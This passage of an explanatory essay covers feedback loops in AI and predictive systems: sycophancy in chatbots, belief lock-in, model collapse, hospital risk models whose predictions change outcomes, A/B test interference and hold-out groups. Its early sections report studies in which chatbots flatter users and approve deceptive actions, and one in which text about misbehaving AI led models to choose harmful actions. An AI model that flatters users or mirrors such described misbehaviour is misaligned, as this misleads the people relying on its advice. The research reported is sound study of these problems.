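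Evidence on what people prefer is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But in the second dataset, from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the margin rose to 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships, where someone may badly need to hear that they are wrong.

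The new studies make it unlikely that preference training is the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. The open models learned preferences mainly from prepared datasets, whereas OpenAI added ratings from people using its product. Developers also take some of their example answers for fine-tuning from existing models. If preference training had made those models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy from their answers before its own preference training began.

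A deployed model can also become more sycophantic without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens in general.

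### Whether users change too

So far, the users' standards have stayed the same while the model learned to satisfy them. If talking to a model also changes people's judgement, their later ratings will partly reflect the influence of earlier models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

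*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, reports that the participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and preferred it. This is a problem for a company that trains on ratings, because the advice that made people behave worse would also get better ratings. However, the experiments measured only the effect of the advice on people and did not train a new model on the participants' preferences.

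In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that interacting with biased AI systems increased people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. They say this is because AI systems tend to amplify biases and because people perceive AI differently from other people.

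A simple case shows how such amplification can work. If 55 out of 100 people call an ambiguous face sad, a model that gives the most common answer will call it sad every time. Suppose people then adopt the model's answer a fifth of the time and otherwise judge as before. The proportion who say "sad" rises to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 100 = 64 percent, so a new model trained on their answers would have training data that favours "sad" even more strongly.

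In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models could entrench the beliefs of whole societies by learning beliefs from people, repeating them to people, and then learning from what those people write. Suppose two people rate a policy at 2 and 8 out of 10, and a model trained on both ratings gives it a 5. If each person moves halfway towards the model, their ratings become 3.5 and 6.5, and a model retrained on those ratings gives 5 again. After four such rounds, their ratings differ by less than 0.4, although neither person has learned anything about the policy.

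Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in simulations with language-model agents. The loop reduced the diversity of beliefs, which shows that the mechanism can work under the assumptions they built in. They also analysed records of real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. This is evidence about real use, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage users to ask for different things. As with recommenders, firmer evidence would require measuring people's beliefs outside the product.

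### Training on text that models wrote

The second loop occurs when developers train each new model on text written by the previous one, and it doesn't require anyone to rate an answer. Rare cases gradually disappear, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Suppose one of 100 sentences written by people mentions a rare disease. A model trained on them learns to mention the disease in 1 percent of its sentences. It then writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, the successor never learns about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on to later models.

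The disease might instead appear two or three times in the new sentences, so its average frequency over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1 percent. But once the disease disappears from the sentences, it can't return. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53 percent after two rounds and almost 75 percent after five. A common illness mentioned in 30 of the 100 sentences has virtually no chance of disappearing in the first round.

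Shumailov and colleagues point out that in real models, which do more than copy frequencies, limited capacity and imperfect training add to the errors from sampling. When they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's output, the model's quality declined. Keeping a tenth of the original human data in each round made the decline much smaller.

The same remedy works in the example. Suppose each new training set has 90 sentences from the last model and 10 new ones from people, who still mention the disease in 1 percent of their sentences. If the models stop mentioning the disease, each later round has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, chance of bringing it back. The loss is then temporary, though it may last many rounds.

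### How much human text is enough

Hardt treats human text as the stable signal in a retraining loop and works out how much of it is needed. Let P* be the probabilities of each possible next word in human text, and let Pₜ be the model's probabilities after t rounds. Each new training set contains a fraction λ of text from the latest model, and the rest is fresh human text. If there is enough data for each model to match its training set exactly, then

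Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ × (Pₜ − P*).

For example, suppose people use a phrase 10 percent of the time and the first model uses it 20 percent of the time. If half of each training set is human text, the error falls from 10 percentage points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If a tenth is human, the error still disappears eventually, but it shrinks by only a tenth each round.

The proportion of human text can even shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that the sum of the proportions over all rounds grows without limit. If the proportions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit, and the error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the error never falls below half of the original.

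In Hardt's equation, the first model's error stays the same if later models train on no human text. This is consistent with the findings on collapse, because the equation assumes unlimited data and so leaves out the chance loss of rare cases. A developer has to deal with both the persistent error and the loss of rare cases, and the best remedy for one may not be the best for the other.

A common practice is to keep all the old data and add new text to it, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found can prevent collapse. Suppose a pool starts with the 100 human sentences and each model adds 100 more. The human sentence about the rare disease never leaves the pool. Each new batch is also a smaller fraction of the pool, so chance variation in a batch has less and less effect on the disease's frequency. The first batch is half of the pool and adds a quarter of the variance that replacing the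 whole data set would have added. Later batches add at most a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, so the total stays below two-thirds of the variance from one full replacement.

However, keeping old data also preserves the errors of early models. Hardt shows that if developers add r units of human text and g units of generated text to the pool in every round, the error remaining after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r/(r + g)). With equal amounts of each, the error shrinks like 1/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. If the developers instead replaced the whole data set each round with an equal mixture of human text and text from the latest model, four rounds would be enough. Keeping the pool protects rare cases better than replacing it, but the models take longer to correct a systematic error.

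These calculations assume that human text doesn't change in response to the models. If people adopt opinions and phrases from the chatbots they use, their writing will carry some of the models' influence into the next training set. Excluding every machine-written sentence would then not make the training text independent of earlier models.

### Text about how AI behaves

Some of the text in a training set describes AI systems, and a model might learn from it how such systems are supposed to act. If so, a widely discussed prediction that AI will deceive people could make models more likely to do so.

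Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

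The experiment comes closer than most to meeting Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The researchers could train otherwise similar models on different descriptions of AI and compare the results, which nobody could do with the depositors of a failing bank. But the researchers added far more of these descriptions than training data normally contains, so the size of the effect in ordinary training may be quite different.

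Warnings about the dangers of AI can also lead developers to prevent the harm, as warnings about the snow leopard led conservationists to do, so the result doesn't imply that people should stop writing about those dangers. Developers can also leave a document out of a training set without removing it from the web, or add examples of good behaviour to balance it.

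## Evaluating a policy that changes the system

A chatbot can get better ratings by flattering the people who rate it, and a hospital's risk score can look less accurate because doctors used it to prevent the harm it predicted. Anyone evaluating such a policy has to distinguish three questions.

- Were the predictions accurate?
- Did the policy lead to better outcomes than people would have had without it?
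- By whose standard are the outcomes better: the one people had before the policy, or the one they have now?

### A successful model that looks wrong

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of kidney damage, and 40 of them would suffer it without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20 percent. Treatment cuts the risk to 10 percent, so only 10 patients suffer kidney damage. An auditor compares the predictions with the results and concludes that the model overstates the risk fourfold, so the hospital retrains it. The new model gives the next 100 patients a risk of 10 percent, so doctors don't treat them, and 40 suffer kidney damage.

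The predictions are off by 30 percentage points both times, so the hospital can't tell from the size of the error whether its doctors prevented 30 cases or failed to prevent them.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that using a model in hospitals changes the data it depends on. The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Lenert and colleagues say that refitting the model may not be the best response, and recommend modelling the treatment together with the outcome.

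In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens when a hospital keeps retraining its risk model. They assumed that a higher score leads to more treatment and that more treatment lowers the risk. As with the motorway forecasts, the scores settle only if the reaction is weak enough. Otherwise they eventually alternate between two values, like the 40 and 10 percent above.

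Repeated retraining can settle on a correct prediction and still leave patients worse off. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. Suppose the amount of treatment is proportional to the score, and a score of 50 brings full treatment. The patient's risk is then 50 − 0.8 × score. With retraining, the score goes from 50 to 10, then 42, then 16.4, and eventually settles near 28, where the prediction is correct. But the patient now gets little more than half the full treatment and has a 28 percent risk. Keeping the original score of 50 would have kept the risk at 10 percent, although that score no longer matched the results.

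Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated three versions of the problem, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the losses. (Specificity is the proportion of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly identifies.)

| What the hospital does | Simulated loss |
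|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9 to 39 percent of its specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new model to predict death | 8 to 15 percent of the new model's specificity |
| Uses both models at once | 1 to 28 percent of each model's effective accuracy |

Acting on one model's predictions can thus worsen another model's performance, because treatment that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The study simulated this effect rather than measuring it in real hospitals, so its figures show only how large the damage could be. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid wants hospitals to track which patients a prediction has affected.

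### A harmful model that looks accurate

A model can also stay accurate because acting on its predictions causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital treats only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These made-up numbers show the result for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

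| Tumour | Six-month survivors if the hospital treats everyone | Six-month survivors if it treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC, the usual measure of how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half.

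A higher AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
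| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper trial.

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 40 percent risk go on to have the outcome. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, though it might still help the hospital plan its beds. It is useless because doctors either treated the same patients as before or changed treatment only for patients on whom it had no effect. In the radiotherapy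 example, checking calibration would at least reveal a change, because the model predicted 40 survivors with fast-growing tumours and only 20 survived. But sicker patients or worse nursing could produce the same gap.

Retraining can make a harmful model worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. The next model, trained on such deaths, puts the chance at zero. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save these patients.

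Official guidance has mostly relied on measures of accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medical regulators recommend monitoring that focuses on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

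### Replaying and reweighting old records

The easiest test is to run a new model on stored records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. *Validation is not enough* describes this as the usual justification for putting AI into clinical use. The records may be cases that the developers set aside, or they may come from a later period or another hospital. Replaying them shows how accurate the model is under similar conditions and can expose a badly built model before it harms anyone, but it can't show how doctors and patients will react. For the kidney model, a replay would confirm the 40 percent risk but wouldn't show whether acting on it helps.

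Off-policy estimation uses old records to estimate the results of a policy that nobody has deployed. Suppose a news site showed article A to a random 800 of 1,000 visitors and article B to the other 200. A got 80 clicks and B got 30. To estimate what would happen if 80 percent of visitors saw B, an analyst counts each click on B as four clicks (0.8/0.2) and each click on A as a quarter of a click (0.2/0.8). The total is 120 + 20 = 140 clicks, or 14 percent of visitors.

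The method requires known probabilities, and it can't evaluate an article that the site never showed. The estimate is also noisier than an ordinary average because it relies heavily on 30 clicks. Feedback causes a different kind of error. The 15 percent click rate for B comes from a time when few people saw it, so the records don't show how readers would respond if it were everywhere. If they tire of it and its click rate drops to 8 percent, the new policy will get 8.4 percent instead of 14 percent.

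Balcarcel and colleagues describe models that predict a patient's risk under a stated treatment, for example 40 percent untreated and 10 percent treated. These predictions don't become wrong when a doctor acts on them. Estimating them requires either data from randomised trials or, because doctors don't choose treatments at random, an assumption that the medical records include everything important that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

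### A/B tests whose arms affect each other

An A/B test randomly gives some people the new policy and others the old one, so it captures people's immediate reactions. But it can't correct a bad measure of success, as OpenAI found when users seemed to like a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It also assumes that each person's result depends only on the version that person gets.

That assumption fails when both versions of a recommender learn from the same data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how it arises. If the new algorithm shows more recent content, its users generate data about that content, and the old algorithm learns from that data too.

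Suppose people watch a video site for 30 minutes a day. A new algorithm tries out unfamiliar videos, which reduces its own users' viewing by 2 minutes a day. The good videos it discovers increase viewing for anyone whose recommendations use the data. This increase is proportional to the share of viewers on the new algorithm, and reaches 6 minutes a day when everyone is on it.

| Comparison | Minutes with the new algorithm | Minutes with the old one | Difference |
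|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against no one (the true effect) | 34 | 30 | +4 |
| Half the users each, shared data | 31 | 33 | −2 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 31 | 30 | +1 |
| Whole groups of users who share no videos | 34 | 30 | +4 |

The ordinary A/B test gets the sign wrong because users of the old algorithm benefit from the discoveries without having to explore. Separating the data gives the right sign but understates the benefit, since only half as many people explore. It also gives each algorithm less data to learn from, and Brennan and colleagues warn that this may hurt one more than the other, especially if the two groups differ in size. Assigning whole groups works perfectly here only because the groups have no videos in common, which is rarely true of real groups.

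Brennan and colleagues found signs of the bias in a test on a large recommender with millions of users. Some countries got an algorithm that promoted recent content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose viewing had overlapped more with the countries that got the new one engaged more with the promoted content. Leakage through shared data would produce this pattern, but countries that watch similar things may also follow the same trends.

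The arms of a test can also affect each other outside the software. Suppose the main road always takes 30 minutes, and a country lane takes 20 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each percent of drivers who use it. A navigation app that sends 1 percent of drivers down the lane saves them 9.8 minutes each. If it sends everyone, the lane takes 40 minutes and each driver loses 10. Running the 1 percent test for more days would only make the estimate of 9.8 minutes more precise. Increasing the share of drivers in steps would reveal the problem, because the saving falls to 5 minutes at 25 percent and disappears at 50.

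### Experiments on hospitals and whole markets

One remedy for such interference is to randomise over larger units. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen caregivers get the model and others don't, as the best test of whether a medical model is safe to deploy. Its main result is the difference in average patient outcomes between the two groups, rather than the model's accuracy. Comparing the same hospital before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time and affected outcomes.

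Larger units give less precise results. Suppose a trial covers 20 hospitals with 500 patients each, and 1 percent of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals. The 10,000 patients then provide about as much information as 1,670 independent patients (10,000/(1 + 499 × 0.01)). Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

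In a market that can't be divided, the experimenter can use a switchback design, which switches everyone back and forth between the two policies. This avoids interference between groups, but the effects of one period may carry over into the next. Suppose a shop sells 100 packets of coffee a week at the normal price and would sell 105 if it permanently lowered the price. If it lowers the price every other week, customers stock up, and it sells 120 packets in the cheap weeks and 80 in the others. Comparing the two sets of weeks gives a gain of 40 packets a week, but the gain from a permanent cut would be 5.

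Longer periods reduce this error and give people time to learn, get bored or change their habits. But they also allow fewer switches in the same time and leave the experiment more exposed to outside events. A firm can't use a two-week test to estimate the effect after two years without a theory of what happens in between.

### Hold-out groups

An organisation can instead leave a random group of people outside the policy for as long as it runs. Comparing this hold-out group with everyone else shows the policy's effect. The organisation can also train its next model on the group's records, which the current model has not distorted.

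Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a year like those in the kidney example and doesn't calculate scores for 100 of them, the hold-out group. If doctors treat nobody in this group, 40 of them suffer kidney damage, as do 90 of the other 900 patients, for a yearly total of 130 cases. A model retrained on the hold-out group still predicts a 40 percent risk, so doctors keep treating the other patients. If the hospital instead retrained the model on all patients each year, the total would alternate between 100 and 400 cases. If it never retrained the model, the total would stay at 100, but only while the underlying risk stayed the same.

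Patients who were scored but not treated are no substitute for a hold-out group, because they differ from the treated patients. Their doctors usually had reasons not to treat them, such as low risk or poor general health.

A group that is too small produces a bad model for everyone, while one that is too large leaves many people without the model's help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as

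total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the size of the hold-out group, k₁ is the average cost for a patient in that group, and k₂(n) is the average cost for the others when the model has learned from n patients. Suppose N is 9,000, the risk of kidney damage is 0.4 in the hold-out group, and it is 0.1 + 3/n for everyone else.

| Size of the hold-out group | Cases in the group | Cases among the others | Total |
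|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 1,157 | 1,197 |
| 300 | 120 | 957 | 1,077 |
| 900 | 360 | 837 | 1,197 |

The best size for the group of patients who go without a score is 300. If the population were four times as large, the best size would be 600, so the proportion of patients without a score falls as the population grows.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also proved that, with frequent updates and a well-chosen hold-out group size, the excess harm compared with a perfect model can be kept proportional to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the hospital never updates its model, or retrains it on patients whose treatment the model has influenced, the excess harm grows at least in proportion to N. For a population 1,000 times as large, the excess harm would be 100 times as great with hold-out groups and at least 1,000 times as great under either alternative. The proof assumes that the underlying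 risk keeps drifting, that more data keep improving the model, and that harm is proportional to the squared error of the predictions. The result applies to large populations, so a small hospital can't rely on it.

The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that some people go without help so that others can have a better model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives make predictions worse for everybody. They apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the hold-out group would get the usual care, including aspirin if a doctor thought they needed it, but no score. They would lose only what the score adds to a doctor's judgement, which should harm them much less than going untreated.

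That makes a hold-out group defensible when ordinary care is decent and the harm is mild. It would be hard to defend in the kidney example, where being in the group quadruples a patient's risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if a hospital cannot leave even one person without a score, it must use a worse model. The hospital could still predict risk with and without treatment, or randomise only patients whose best treatment is uncertain.

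A hold-out group also has to be unaffected by the policy in practice. Doctors who see a model's scores for most patients may learn which factors affect the scores and apply that knowledge to the rest, and drivers without a navigation app still get stuck behind those who have one. Assigning whole wards or towns reduces this leakage but makes the estimate less precise, as described above.

### When the sample reacts differently from the population

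Organisations often try a model on a sample of people before giving it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse how misleading such a trial can be when both the sample and the population react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population defies them. Their example is a navigation app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it throughout the Bay Area.

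Suppose the app forecasts the fraction p of drivers who will cross a bridge. Test users trust the app so much that exactly p of them cross, whatever p is. Drivers outside the test do the opposite of what it predicts, so 1 − p of them cross. If the app forecasts 0.9, the test shows no error and retraining changes nothing. After the full release, only 0.1 of drivers cross, and the forecast is wrong by 0.8.

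Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far the error in the population can exceed the error in the sample. Part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, and another part increases with the proportion of the sample that reacted. In their example from German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 (about 3 percent) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The limit on the gap was about 0.30, with 0.01 from sampling and 0.29 from reactions. Always predicting a probability of one half would give an error of 0.69 on the same scale, so a limit of 0.30 is too loose to reassure an employment agency much.

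The result implies a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. In a partly simulated version, the agency gave job training to between 1 and 50 percent of people, starting with those at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. The more people it trained, the weaker the guarantee became for the rest of the country.

They advise keeping the initial model, which the organisation fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later rounds only to estimate how many people will react. Suppose 30, 50 and 40 people in a sample of 1,000 react in three successive rounds. Using only the worst round, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 6.1 percent of the population will react. With all three rounds, that figure falls to 4.6 percent.

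This advice gives the tightest guarantee, but the initial model may not always perform best. The guarantee also assumes a random sample, which a trial confined to one city doesn't provide. If people's reactions depend on how many others use the model, as on the country lane, the share who react in a small trial may not predict the share who will react later. The theory also concerns how accurately the model predicts unemployment, not whether the training helps people find work.

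### When people's standards have changed

If a policy may have changed what people want, an evaluation should report the policy's results against three sets of preferences: those people had at the start, those they have now, and those the hold-out group has now. This requires recording preferences before deployment, preferably outside the product, and later asking both groups to rate the same things.

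Suppose a video site's users rate films at 8 and short clips at 4. The site replaces a feed of 80 percent films with one of 80 percent clips. A year later, users with the new feed rate films at 5 and clips at 7, while the hold-out group still rates them at 8 and 4.

| Standard | Value of the old feed | Value of the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users' original preferences | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Users' current preferences | 5.4 | 6.6 |
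| Hold-out group's current preferences | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The new feed would count as a success if it were evaluated only by current preferences, but the other rows suggest that it does well now because it created those preferences. A different pattern of disagreement between the rows would probably have a different explanation.

| Original | Current | Hold-out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
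| Worse | Better | Worse | The policy changed people's preferences in its own favour |
| Worse | Better | Better | Preferences changed for reasons unrelated to the policy |
| Better | Better | Worse | Preferences moved on elsewhere, and the policy may be holding its users back |
| Better | Worse | Better | Experience of the policy turned people against it |

The case for a policy is strongest when all three standards favour it, though it can still do harm that none of these people notice. When the standards conflict, the hold-out group shows whether the policy caused the change but not whether the change was good. To judge that, evaluators have to look at how the change came about, for example whether people learned something true, chose to be influenced, and could have stopped. They should publish all three results rather than an average, which would hide the conflict that readers need to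 judge.

### A checklist

1. Before deployment, write down which outcomes matter and record what people want.
2. Save every prediction, who saw it, and what they did about it.
3. Use old records to reject bad models, not to prove that a policy will help.
4. Simulate the plan for updating the model as well as the model itself.
5. Report accuracy and outcomes separately, and don't retrain or withdraw a model because of its accuracy alone.
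6. List the ways in which people in different arms of a test could affect each other, and randomise over units large enough to contain those effects.
7. Run the test for longer than the reaction takes, and expand the policy in steps.
8. Keep a random hold-out group if the cost to its members is acceptable. Otherwise, state what evidence will replace it.
9. If preferences may have moved, report the results by the original, current and hold-out standards.
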